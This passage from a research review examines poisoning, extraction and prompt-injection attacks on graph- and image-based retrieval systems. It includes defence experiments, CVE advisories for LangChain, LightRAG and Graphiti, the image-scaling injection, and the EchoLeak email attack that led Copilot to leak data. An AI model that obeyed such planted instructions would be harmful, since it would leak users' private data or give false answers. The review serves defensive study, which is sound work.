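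ColPali isn't immune, since it ranked Zhuang and colleagues' page first for 10.3 per cent of new queries. They used many more training queries, allowed larger pixel changes and didn't try to control the answer. A white-box attack that fails under tight limits may therefore succeed under looser ones.

### Defences for page stores

Retrieving five pages instead of one stopped attacks that Shereen and colleagues had optimised for a single retrieved page. When they optimised the image for five pages, the attack regained part of its effect with CLIP but had almost none with the two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME. This test used only one generator.

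Shereen and colleagues also had a vision-language model judge whether each answer was relevant to the question. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5 accepted at most 3 per cent of the attacked answers on average, while SmolVLM accepted 22 per cent in the targeted attack. When the attacker knew the judge and optimised the image to fool it too, the judges accepted 86 to 100 per cent of the attacked answers. Images that fooled one judge didn't fool the others. The researchers conclude that a judge doesn't improve robustness, but their results support this only when the attacker knows which judge the system uses. They tested only attacked answers, so the results don't show how many good answers the judges would reject.

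Rewriting users' questions cut the share of poisoned pages ranked first from 40–60 per cent to 20 per cent with ColPali, but gave little protection with CLIP or GME. Shereen and colleagues expect that comparing answers based on different pages would easily expose a single poisoned image, though they didn't test this. The comparison would be less useful if only one genuine page contained the answer.

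### Images made for one model and used on another

Zhang and colleagues found that how well hubs transfer between models depends heavily on how closely the models are related. They optimised hubs for three of their four encoders at a time and tested them on the fourth. The hubs ranked first for 76.9 per cent of captions with ImageBind and 76.2 per cent with OpenCLIP-ViT, whose visual encoder ImageBind reuses. With the other two encoders, they ranked first for 0.2 per cent or less.

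Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on an example image-search application from Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. The application used a private variant of CLIP, and the attacker optimised the hub on a public one. In a store of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 7.5 per cent of picture queries and reached the top five for 31.7 per cent. The white-box hub, with the public encoder, ranked first about as often but reached the top five for 61.0 per cent, so the researchers' description of the two results as comparable holds only for first place. The test shows that a private variant can remain vulnerable, but not that Pinecone's customers are equally exposed.

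Liang and colleagues' Vis-Poison attack changes a picture's visible content instead of optimising the image. They also describe the transfer of optimised images as limited, citing *Adversarial attacks against modern vision-language models* by Alejandro Paredes La Torre (2026). Judging by its title, that paper is about the kind of model that writes the answers, so the transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Shereen and colleagues are more direct evidence about retrieval.

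An attacker without a similar model could instead adjust a picture by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 queries to the target's encoder to produce hubs that ranked first for 0.7 to 5.0 per cent of captions. This method needs the similarity scores or embeddings, and someone who sees only a chatbot's answers would have much less information.

The measured success rate of optimised images was close to zero when the target's encoder was secret and unrelated, so white-box success doesn't show that an outsider can poison such a service. But a service that keeps its encoder's name secret may still use a public one, as many systems do. An attacker can optimise one image for several likely encoders or upload a separate image for each. An attacker with a user account could then ask unrelated questions and see whether any of the images affected the answers. An employee may already know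 which encoder the system uses.

A secret encoder is a useful obstacle to attackers if it has little in common with public ones. A hospital that uses standard CLIP should assume that the white-box results apply to it, and switching to a newer page retriever would probably protect it better than hiding CLIP's name. Newer retrievers also handled ordinary searches better in Shereen and colleagues' tests, where CLIP ranked a correct page first for 21 per cent of questions, GME for 58 per cent and ColPali for 67 per cent.

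## Controlled comparisons of text, graph and image attacks

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG, which plants passages in a text store, succeeded on 52 per cent of Natural Questions benchmark questions answered by GPT-4o. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 88 per cent for the same model and benchmark. One likely reason is the number of planted passages. The retrieval scores in the first paper are consistent with one planted passage among five retrieved, whereas PoisonedRAG normally plants five per question. Running several attacks on the same system with the same scoring rule avoids this problem.

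### Two attacks on one set of building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis by Yingyan He (November 2026), makes a controlled comparison of a text attack and a graph attack. It used a LightRAG index of two UK government documents on building regulations, with 850 text chunks, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. Most of the 150 test questions asked for a number, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and the attacker aimed to make the system give a specific wrong number.

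Yingyan He registered ten hypotheses, with their tests and thresholds, before running any attack. This keeps a researcher from choosing whichever comparison turns out well. One hypothesis was that the graph attack would succeed more often than the text attack.

The text attack follows PoisonedRAG. The graph attack adapts GRAGPoison, which plants a false relation that several answers depend on. The adapted attack's passages name an entity that appears in more than one part of the regulations, such as hot water, and make a false claim about where a rule applies. Both attacks plant five passages per question.

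DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered every question three times. An attack succeeded on a question only if at least two of the three answers gave the attacker's value, gave no correct value and were not refusals. No answer from the unpoisoned system met these conditions in 450 attempts, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the results.

The text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. Both succeeded on 13, only the text attack on 20, and only the graph attack on 9. The prediction was therefore wrong, but the opposite claim, that text attacks are stronger, is still uncertain. If the two attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9 would occur about 6 per cent of the time. These results count the seven questions for which no graph attack could be built as failures of the graph attack. Without those questions, the text attack succeeded on 31 and the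 graph attack on 22.

The text attack's average success rate per answer rose from 13 per cent with one planted passage per question to 24 per cent with five. LightRAG already found the planted passage when there was only one, so the extra passages didn't improve retrieval, but the share of the answers' cited sources that were planted rose from about 22 to 42 per cent.

In a later test with the graph switched off, LightRAG searched only the text chunks and still answered 53 of 75 targeted questions correctly after the text attack. With the graph on, the same planted passages removed every correct value from 60 per cent of answers, so at most 40 per cent can have been fully correct. The graph may have made the text attack more harmful, perhaps because the false claims reached the model both as passages and as descriptions of entities and relations. But each question was asked only once in the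 test without the graph, and the change of search method may also have changed which genuine passages the model received. Yingyan He draws no conclusion from this test about the graph's contribution.

### Why GRAGPoison did better elsewhere

The result of 22 out of 150 is far below the success rates of up to 98 per cent that Liang and colleagues reported for GRAGPoison, probably in large part because their main measure counts any wrong answer as a success. In the LightRAG experiment, the graph attack removed every correct value from about 51 per cent of answers but put the attacker's value in their place in only about 17 per cent of all answers. Counting every answer that lost its correct values as a success would have roughly tripled the attack's success rate.

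The graph attack also had less to exploit, because only 60 of the 143 questions it could attack shared the attacked entity with another target. On those 60, the graph attack succeeded on 9 and the text attack on 11. On the other 83, the graph attack succeeded on 13 and the text attack on 20. The gap is smaller where questions share an entity, but there are too few questions to be sure that sharing is the reason. The budget of five passages per question also removed GRAGPoison's advantage of needing fewer texts.

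The corpus may also have mattered, because regulations state exact values in numbered paragraphs and LightRAG usually retrieved the genuine paragraph alongside the planted ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GRAGPoison was also much weaker on cancer guidelines than on MuSiQue.

Finally, the adapted attack left out GRAGPoison's claim that the false relation is more recent than the true one. Yingyan He reports that Liang and colleagues found this claim to be the most influential part of the cover story. A small separate test of such claims planted invented 2026 amendments to three rules, and all 18 answers repeated the false value and said that it had replaced the old one. None counted as a successful attack, because the answers also mentioned the old value. The scoring rule marked ten as fully correct, although a builder who followed them would have used the wrong measurement.

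### Three defences, switched on and off

Yingyan He then tested three defences against the graph attack, in every combination:

- The source filter lowers the rank of passages whose document isn't on a list of approved files.
- The graph check deletes relations whose numbers contradict a table of official values.
- The answer check uses a separate model to judge whether the cited text supports each sentence. If it doesn't, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

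The test used 72 poisoned questions and 78 others. The table gives percentages, and a refusal counts as an incorrect answer.

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Source filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Graph check | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
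| Source filter and graph check | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Source filter and answer check | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 23.1 |

All three defences together reduced the attack's success to zero, but mostly by refusing to answer. The system then gave fewer correct answers to poisoned questions than with no defence, and its accuracy on the other questions fell from 89.7 to 23.1 per cent. In this test, the answer check flagged answers only as unconfirmed, never as contradicted by a source.

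The source filter worked far better, but it removes anything that isn't on its list, whether or not it is false, and in the main test the list contained every genuine document. A variant of the filter that used a different part of LightRAG's search lowered accuracy on the unpoisoned store by 32 percentage points.

The filter also missed the planted claims that LightRAG had copied into its descriptions of entities and relations while building the graph. Those descriptions don't record which document they came from. With the filter on, the attack still succeeded in five answers, none of which cited a planted passage. In a later run, Yingyan He captured the full prompt for two questions of this kind and found the false claim in the descriptions every time.

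Content from genuine documents got past the filter in the same way. When a 2026 amendment was in the store but not on the list, the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when it was on the list and 3 when it wasn't in the store. The filter blocked the amendment's passages but not the descriptions based on them. To keep unapproved text out, an operator has to check documents against the list before LightRAG builds the graph.

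The graph check had no measurable effect, partly because the attack involved disputing where a rule applies instead of changing the rule's number. An attacker who knew about the defences did no better, but this is weak evidence of security because the source filter removed all of that attacker's passages and the attacker didn't revise them after seeing the results.

The model's confidence ratings were a poor warning of wrong answers. After the text attack, the model gave its highest rating to 134 answers to targeted questions, and only 12 per cent of those answers were correct.

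### Altered questions and deleted links

The comparison on building regulations found no sign that a graph protects against planted text, but *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found some protection. It tested earlier attacks on plain RAG and on a graph system with the same questions, and several of the attacks harmed plain RAG much more. The comparison used one dataset (HotpotQA), one retriever and one small model (Llama 3 8B).

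The protection seems to depend on how the system searches the graph. Tang and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG lowered this score by 3 to 4 points in their main graph system, but by 13 and 16 points when they used two other ways of selecting evidence from the same graph. But on MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG reduced the main system's score by more than two fifths. The main system also reranks its passages, which could explain some of its resistance on HotpotQA, but the researchers didn't test it without the reranker.

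Their own attacks alter the user's question, not the documents, so that the retriever misses passages it would otherwise have found. They defined three levels of access, each including the one before. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three datasets and three retrievers.

| Attacker's access | Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Ranking of retrieved passages | Replaces up to five words with synonyms | 19.8 | 19.7 |
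| Retriever's parameters | Calculates which replacements do most harm | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Graph retrieved for the question | Also deletes 5 per cent of its triples | 13.9 | 14.1 |

At the first level, the attacker tries synonyms and keeps those that reduce this loss:

L = (1/K) Σᵢ wᵢ × max(K − rᵢ + 1, 0)

K is the number of passages retrieved, and rᵢ is the new rank of a passage that the original question retrieved. The weight wᵢ is larger for passages that originally ranked higher. If a question retrieves three notes from the hospital store, the notes have weights of 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and the loss starts at 0.85. If a synonym moves the top note to third place and the other two out of the results, the loss falls to 0.21, so the attacker keeps the synonym.

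The deletions target triples that connect the main entities of different documents. On HotpotQA, deleting them without altering the question lowered the F1 score only from 55.8 to 52.8. The deletions affected retrieval more when the attacker also used synonyms in the question. The F1 score for finding supporting sentences was 38.3 without an attack, 37.9 with synonyms alone, 37.0 with deletions alone and 31.3 with both. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph can recover evidence that a slightly altered question misses, as long as the links remain.

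It is less clear who would carry out such an attack. Users who alter their own questions harm only their own answers, so the attacker would have to change someone else's question on its way to the retriever. Deleting triples requires an insider or a compromised system. The altered questions had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the originals, but this doesn't guarantee the same meaning, so some of the worse answers may be reasonable replies to a different question.

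### Chunking, reranking and larger stores

Nie and colleagues tested text poisoning on systems that cut documents into chunks and rerank what they retrieve, as many real systems do. Without these steps, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 84 to 93 per cent of questions, depending on the model and dataset. With both steps, the rate fell to between 12 and 17 per cent. Two newer attacks also became much weaker.

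Their explanation is that chunking separates the parts of a planted document that need to work together. They measured how much of the document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk:

signal retention = highest similarity of any chunk / similarity of the whole document

For PoisonedRAG, the median was 0.32 with chunks of 128 characters, so a planted document with a similarity of 0.8 would typically have no chunk above about 0.26. Since 128 characters is about 20 words, the text that matches the question can easily end up in a different chunk from the false answer. A reranker ranks chunks higher when they answer the question on their own, so it tends to drop both.

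Chunking and reranking stop attacks that aren't designed to get past them, but offer much less protection against one that is. Nie and colleagues' own attack, CRCP, writes passages in which each chunk contains both the subject of the question and the false answer, and optimises them on a reranker similar to the target's. CRCP succeeded on 89 to 96 per cent of questions in the main test with chunking and reranking, and on 70 to 86 per cent with the smallest chunks.

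It is uncertain which part of CRCP matters most. Nie and colleagues write that removing the reranking objective weakens it most, to about 56 per cent, but in their table, removing the objective that keeps each chunk coherent weakens it more, to about 43 per cent.

Their definition of success is also looser than the one in the LightRAG experiment. Before chunking and reranking, 91.3 per cent of Llama 2's answers to Natural Questions matched PoisonedRAG's false answer, while 33.2 per cent contained the correct one. At least 24.5 per cent must therefore have contained both, and these would not have counted as successes under the stricter definition.

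Nie and colleagues didn't test graphs or images. Graph systems also split documents into chunks, so putting an entity and a false claim in different chunks might keep the false relation out of the graph, but this is untested. The LightRAG experiment ran without reranking. Ha and colleagues used a reranker in some of their image-poisoning tests, but a single image has no direct equivalent of text chunks.

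Larger test sets also seem to make poisoning harder. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but much less well on the expanded ones. The abstract describes multimodal RAG as still susceptible to poisoning but gives no success rate to compare with the text results.

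None of these comparisons includes text, graph and image attacks on the same store. Poisoned-MRAG comes closest because it also tests PoisonedRAG on image-text pairs.

### Test conditions

The table compares how researchers tested some of the main attacks on text, graph and image stores.

| Attack | Store | Models tested | Attacker's access | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and graph poisoning of building regulations | 850 chunks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Adds documents | Attacker's value, no correct value and no refusal in two of three answers |
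| CRCP | Three public question sets | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Qwen2.5-7B, Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B | Adds documents; has a similar reranker | Answer matches the attacker's |
| Altered questions and deleted triples | Documents from three question sets | Mainly Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B | Alters the question; sees rankings, retriever or graph | Lower F1 score |
| GRASP | 5,000 emails or 5,000 medical dialogues | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 30B | User account | Recovers a relation with the right entities, type and direction |
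| Hop-Decayed Influence | 6,328 to 440,020 stored structures | GPT-4o-mini | Writes to the index | Wrong answer to a question previously answered correctly |
| Oracle Poisoning | 42 million nodes; simulated for the main model comparison | Nine, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Writes to the graph | Agent accepts the false claim |
| ShadowMerge | 22 interactions per memory | GPT-5.5 | Sends one message | Attacker's chosen answer |
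| MrM | 5,000 photographs | Eight, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | User account and a copy of the image | Finds a stored image, with 5 per cent false alarms |
| Poisoned-MRAG | 481,782 or 335,135 image-text pairs | Eight vision-language models | Adds pairs; knows the exact query | Attacker's chosen answer |
| Vis-Poison | 30,000 pictures | Six, including Kimi-K2.6 | Adds a picture; knows the question | Attacker's chosen answer |
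| M3Att | More than 4,000 medical entries | GPT-4o and others | Adds entries; has similar images and the encoder | Lower accuracy |

Most of the named models were old by late 2026. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 from 2024. DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in 2025. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 came out in 2026 but had successors by the autumn. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was still current, as its provider began serving it in September 2026.

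The experiment with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had low poisoning rates, but its definition of success was unusually strict, so it doesn't show that newer models resist poisoning better. In the GRASP experiment, the newer models were no safer against extraction than the older one.

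## Reported flaws in deployed products

The experiments so far ran on systems that researchers had set up themselves, except for those on the code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked and on the Pinecone image search. Public security advisories, by contrast, cover software that organisations use. An advisory usually gives the flaw a CVE number (an identifier from a shared public catalogue), a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected versions. It establishes that the flaw existed, but seldom shows whether anyone used it against an organisation.

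### When the model writes the database query

In some graph-based RAG systems, a language model translates the user's question into Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j graph database, and the software runs the query instead of searching by similarity. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models, has a component for this called GraphCypherQAChain. If a doctor asks what Keller takes, the model writes a query for the "takes" relations of the Keller node, the database returns prednisone, and the model puts this answer into a sentence.

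A user can word a request so that the model writes a very different query. NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, the US government's October 2024 entry on this flaw, lists the possible harms as reading, changing or deleting data, including other customers' data in a shared database. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to SQL Injection in GraphCypherQAChain* credits Liad Levy with the discovery and describes how one request could delete every node.

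This route is more direct than the laboratory extraction attacks, which recovered a graph piece by piece, because a single Cypher query can search the whole graph. In LangChain's current published code, the component keeps only the first ten results by default, but it applies this limit after the query has run, so the limit can't stop a deletion. The operator can also leave some types of node out of the database description given to the model, but those nodes stay in the database and a query can still retrieve them.

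NVD lists only version 0.2.5 of LangChain as affected. OSV's *GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists all versions of the main package before 0.2.0 and versions 0.2.0 to 0.2.18 of a companion package, langchain-community. The flaw was fixed in langchain-community 0.2.19. Someone running langchain-community 0.2.10 who read only the NVD entry could have concluded that their installation was safe. LangChain's JavaScript edition had the same flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-7042 Detail*.

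The severity scores differ even more. NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, scored the Python flaw 9.8, while huntr, the bug-bounty platform that registered it, scored it 4.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* also gives 4.9 and rates the impact as low, because LangChain tells operators in its documentation to restrict access and the attack needs an endpoint that accepts user input. NIST assumed an easy attack over the network with serious damage, while the lower score is based on a difficult local attack with limited damage. A public chatbot whose database account can delete anything is much closer to NIST's assumptions.

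The current component still runs the query that the model writes, but it won't start until the developer sets an option acknowledging the danger. LangChain advises giving the database account only the permissions it needs. A read-only account would prevent deletion, but users could still read everything the account can read. GCVE (2024), another vulnerability database, lists the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that exploitation has been demonstrated.

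Other products made similar mistakes. Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building language-model applications, has a component of the same name that passed user input into the query process without proper checks until version 3.1.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41274* (2026). The library neo4j-graphrag also ran model-written queries directly. According to the security company Aikido, the library has, since version 1.16.0, had the database classify each query before running it, and it rejects any that isn't read-only. This blocks a command to delete Keller's record but still allows a query for her diagnosis, because that query only reads data.

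In Graphiti, one of the memory systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the path from input to harm ran through an agent. GCVE's *GHSA-GG5M-55JJ-8M5G* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The attacker gets text in front of an agent that can search the memory.
2. The text persuades the agent to search for a type of entity whose name contains database commands.
3. Graphiti inserts that name into its query, and the database runs the commands.

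The attacker could then read, change or delete data, including data belonging to other groups of users. Version 0.28.2 fixed this in March 2026 by checking the names before using them. Installations using the Kuzu database were unaffected because they passed the names as data, separate from the command. The update doesn't prevent ShadowMerge, the attack by Luo and colleagues, because it needs no software flaw.

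### LightRAG servers open to outsiders

The LightRAG advisories are more relevant to the experiments because LightRAG is one of the graph systems that researchers attacked most often. Through version 1.5.4, the LightRAG server accepted connections from other machines and required no login unless the operator had set one up. OSV's *CVE-2026-61808* (2026) scores this flaw 9.8 and reports that an outsider without an account could read the indexed documents, upload or delete documents, and modify the knowledge graph. If a hospital had tried LightRAG on a spare computer with the default settings, anyone who could reach it over the network could have read Keller's notes.

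Operators who did set up a login faced other flaws:

| Operator's set-up | What an attacker could do | Corrected in |
|---|---|---|
| No login | Use the server freely | 1.5.5rc1 |
| An API key (a shared password for programs) and no user accounts | Forge a guest pass, which the server accepted before checking the key | 1.5.4 |
| User accounts, with the default signing secret | Forge proof of having logged in | A release after 1.4.10 |
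| User accounts | Guess passwords at full speed, without a limit | 1.5.5 |

Both forgeries were possible because LightRAG's public code contained a default secret for signing tokens, the small pieces of data that a server issues after a login and then accepts as proof of identity. Anyone could use that secret to sign a token for a server whose operator hadn't replaced it. GCVE's *GHSA-MCWW-4HXQ-HFR3* (2026) reported this in April for servers with user accounts, and the first fix covered only those servers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-61740* (2026) reports that the flaw remained on servers that used only an API key, which LightRAG's documentation offered as a way to protect them.

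OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3474* (2026) describes another flaw, which let any malicious website send requests to the LightRAG server in the name of a logged-in user who visited the site. Aikido (2026) also found a Cypher flaw in versions 1.4.0 to 1.4.10, where a user could influence the database query by sending a crafted workspace name with a request.

These flaws weaken the objection that an attacker who can edit a graph must already be an insider. An attacker who uses them to open the source documents also doesn't need an extraction attack to reconstruct relations from answers. But most are ordinary web-security mistakes that could also occur in a server for plain text, so they don't show that graphs are less secure than text.

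Two flaws that LightRAG fixed in version 1.5.5 did depend on how RAG works. The security site vuln.today describes both. In one, an attacker with permission to add documents could hide web code in a document. When another user's question retrieved that document, the answer could include the code, which the user's browser would then run. The code could copy the user's access token and act as that user. The attacker didn't have to send the victim anything, because an ordinary question could retrieve the document.

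The other flaw was in how the server downloaded pictures linked in uploaded documents. A specially written address could make it download a page from the organisation's internal network instead and add the contents to the store. An attacker with a user account might then have learned the contents by asking about them. The attack worked only on networks with an uncommon kind of address translation.

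### Instructions that appear when an image shrinks

Many products that accept images shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack that exploits this step. An attacker can prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size but contains readable instructions once the software has shrunk it (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

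Suppose the software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every four-by-four block. An attacker who changes only those pixels alters a sixteenth of the original picture but controls the entire smaller one. Real products usually blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to calculate which combination of changes will produce the intended smaller picture. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, the researchers adjusted brightness and colour, especially in dark parts of the picture.

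The affected products included Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. In a demonstration without real victims, the researchers got some of these products, including the command-line tool, to send out a user's data. The weakness lies in a common way of preparing images, so fixing one product leaves others exposed. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, showing users the image the model will receive, and asking for confirmation before any sensitive action.

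In this attack, the picture is part of the user's input, but an attacker could presumably also upload such a picture to a multimodal RAG database and wait for the system to retrieve it. A person reviewing uploads at full size wouldn't see the instructions, and a filter that extracts text from the original file could miss them too. The filter would have to examine the version that the answering model receives. The attack might be harder against a RAG system, because the encoder and the answering model may shrink the picture to different sizes.

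### An email that made Copilot send data out

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) comes closest to an attack on RAG in a product that many organisations use. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and documents, so outsiders can send an email containing text that Copilot may retrieve. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how an attacker without an account needed only one crafted email to extract data, and the victim did not have to do anything.

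In the toy hospital, the attack would work roughly like this. An outsider emails Dr Osei a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. When the doctor later asks about Keller, the assistant retrieves both the email and Keller's notes. The model follows the instructions and writes a web address that includes the word "sarcoidosis". When the doctor's software contacts that address, the attacker's server receives the diagnosis. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that researchers had already found this general pattern in a dozen products. Many such attacks require the victim to click a link, but EchoLeak didn't.

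The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and its filter for removing links. It also got past the browser's restrictions on which servers a page may contact, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* notes. Permissions on the hospital's records wouldn't have helped, because Dr Osei was allowed to read everything the assistant retrieved.

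Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to update because Copilot runs only as a hosted service. Microsoft published its advisory in June and rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use.

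EchoLeak confirms that one planted text can make a commercial assistant disclose other texts it has retrieved. Most of the poisoning experiments on graphs and images didn't test for such disclosure. EchoLeak doesn't demonstrate the recovery of a hidden graph or a collection of images. The attacker received only what the assistant could retrieve for one user, and the published accounts give no leakage rate or coverage to compare with the laboratory results.

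### Why missing reports are weak evidence

None of these advisories and reports documents a real theft or poisoning of a graph or image store. As of 27 November 2026, the security company OffSeq had no record of anyone exploiting the forged guest pass, one of the LightRAG flaws, and had seen no attack traffic on its own sensors (*CVE-2026-61740*, 2026). It estimated a 1.6 per cent chance of exploitation within the next 30 days and warned readers not to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

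That warning is sound, partly because attackers may not need much help. Vuln.today found no public exploit code for any of the seven LightRAG flaws it lists, although it labels each one "POC". But it notes that the developers' fix for the forged guest pass includes a test, which anyone can read, showing how easy the forgery is.

Sensors and lists of exploited flaws also miss some attacks. A company's sensors can record attacks on the sensors themselves, but not a query to a hospital's private server. A flaw is listed only if someone notices an attack and reports it. Extraction through ordinary-looking questions is easy to miss. Poisoning is also easy to miss, because the victim sees only a plausible wrong answer and graph indexes often lack integrity checks.

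The CVE catalogue records flaws in particular products, such as a missing password check, so many of the attacks in the experiments would never receive a CVE number. GRASP works through a valid account, and a forged referral letter enters the graph through the normal route, so there may be no faulty code to correct in either case. An empty catalogue is therefore weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A long list of advisories can mean that many people have examined a product's public code, so LightRAG isn't necessarily less secure than a system with fewer advisories.

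A simple calculation shows how little silence can prove. If n thefts have taken place and each independently has a probability r of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them is:

P(no reports) = (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose one theft in twenty becomes public, so r is 0.05. The chance that none of ten thefts becomes public is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For 58 thefts, it is about 5 per cent. If half of all thefts became public, the chance for ten thefts would be only about 0.1 per cent, and the lack of reports would be reassuring. Nobody knows the true value of r for graph and image stores.

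The lack of reported abuse is stronger evidence that none occurred for EchoLeak than for LightRAG, because Microsoft runs the affected service and can search its own records for signs of the attack, though outsiders can't check those records. Each LightRAG operator keeps separate logs, and an operator who never set up a login may be unable to reliably tell a colleague's visit from a stranger's.

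## What surveys count, and why this research came later

Published studies are easier to count than unreported attacks, and several surveys from 2026 help show how many of these studies concern graphs or images. Xu and colleagues document their search most fully. They searched five databases for works released between May 2020 and April 2026 that had a RAG term and a security term in the title or abstract. The search returned 17,256 records, or 8,262 without duplicates. A language model screened the abstracts and then the full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these, and citations led to three more.

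Of the 135 works, 64 mainly present attacks, 56 present defences and 15 evaluate existing methods. Judging by the survey's descriptions, five attacks target graph-based RAG and six target multimodal RAG (together 17 per cent of all attacks). Another attack, SMA, tests membership in both multimodal and other stores. Only three defences (5 per cent) cover graph-based or multimodal RAG. AURA and *Retrieval Pivot* protect graphs, and MMA-RAGT isolates untrusted material in multimodal agents.

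Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) found papers for their survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, by starting from four papers on text attacks, following citations in both directions and adding keyword searches. They don't say how many papers they found in total. They discuss five graph studies and three image studies in an appendix on variants of RAG, but include none of the eight in their main table of attacks. The appendix leaves out the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues extracted stored images.

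Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report analysing 152 papers, but their reference list has only 142 entries, some of them on language models in general. In their introduction, they describe the search only as systematic and extensive. They cover one attack on graphs and two on multimodal systems. They report that 28.4 per cent of the literature concerns data poisoning, 14.9 per cent general defence frameworks and 10.4 per cent privacy preservation. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers if the total is 67 (19, 10 and 7 papers) or 134, but not if it is 152, so they probably describe only some of the papers reviewed.

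Two further surveys organise the literature in ways that make the gap hard to measure. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) searched seven databases and sorted systems by where they run, such as in the cloud or on a phone. None of the search terms they list refers to graphs or images, and they don't give the total number of papers in their account of the method. *SoK* (2026) systematically reviews 72 papers on RAG and privacy and groups them by type of risk.

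### What the counts leave out

Even the count by Xu and colleagues is incomplete. Their experts kept fewer than a quarter of the 552 eligible works, so the share of graph and image studies in the full set could be higher or lower. At least six graph and image attacks released before the cut-off are missing from their list of 64: *RAG Safety*, MrM and PoisonedEye from 2025, and KEPo, GRASP and MM-MEPA (by Edemacu and Shokri) from early 2026. Adding them would raise the share of graph and image attacks from 17 to 24 per cent, but many text attacks are presumably missing too.

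The search terms would also miss a study of image retrieval that never mentions RAG, even if its attack would work on a multimodal RAG system. The 64 attacks don't include *Adversarial Hubness* or Zhuang and colleagues' attack using poisoned page scans. Each paper gets only one main category, so *Retrieval Pivot* counts only as a defence.

A low share doesn't prove that researchers neglect graphs either. If one RAG system in 13 used a graph, five graph attacks out of 64 would be about proportionate, but the surveys count papers, not installed systems.

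### Dates of the first studies

The order of the first studies is better evidence of a delay. PoisonedRAG and *The Good and the Bad*, in which Zeng and colleagues extracted private text, began much of the work on text stores in early 2024. The table uses the month of first public release, which is part of a preprint's identifier. Each delay is counted from the text study in the same row.

| Type of attack | Text | Graphs | Images |
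|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | PoisonedRAG, February 2024 | Liang and colleagues, January 2025 (11 months) | *MM-POISONRAG*, February 2025 (12 months) |
| Extraction | *The Good and the Bad*, February 2024 | Liu and colleagues, August 2025 (18 months) | Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 (15 months) |

The delays would be different if measured by conference dates. *The Good and the Bad* appeared at ACL in August 2024, and the graph extraction study by Liu and colleagues appeared there in July 2026, so the gap would be 23 months instead of 18.

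The delays also depend on which study counts as the first. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already placed instructions in content that a model would retrieve. If that counts as text poisoning, the delays for graphs and images grow by about a year. *Adversarial Hubness*, from December 2024, would shorten the delay for images to ten months if it counted as the first image study, but the paper tested only retrieval.

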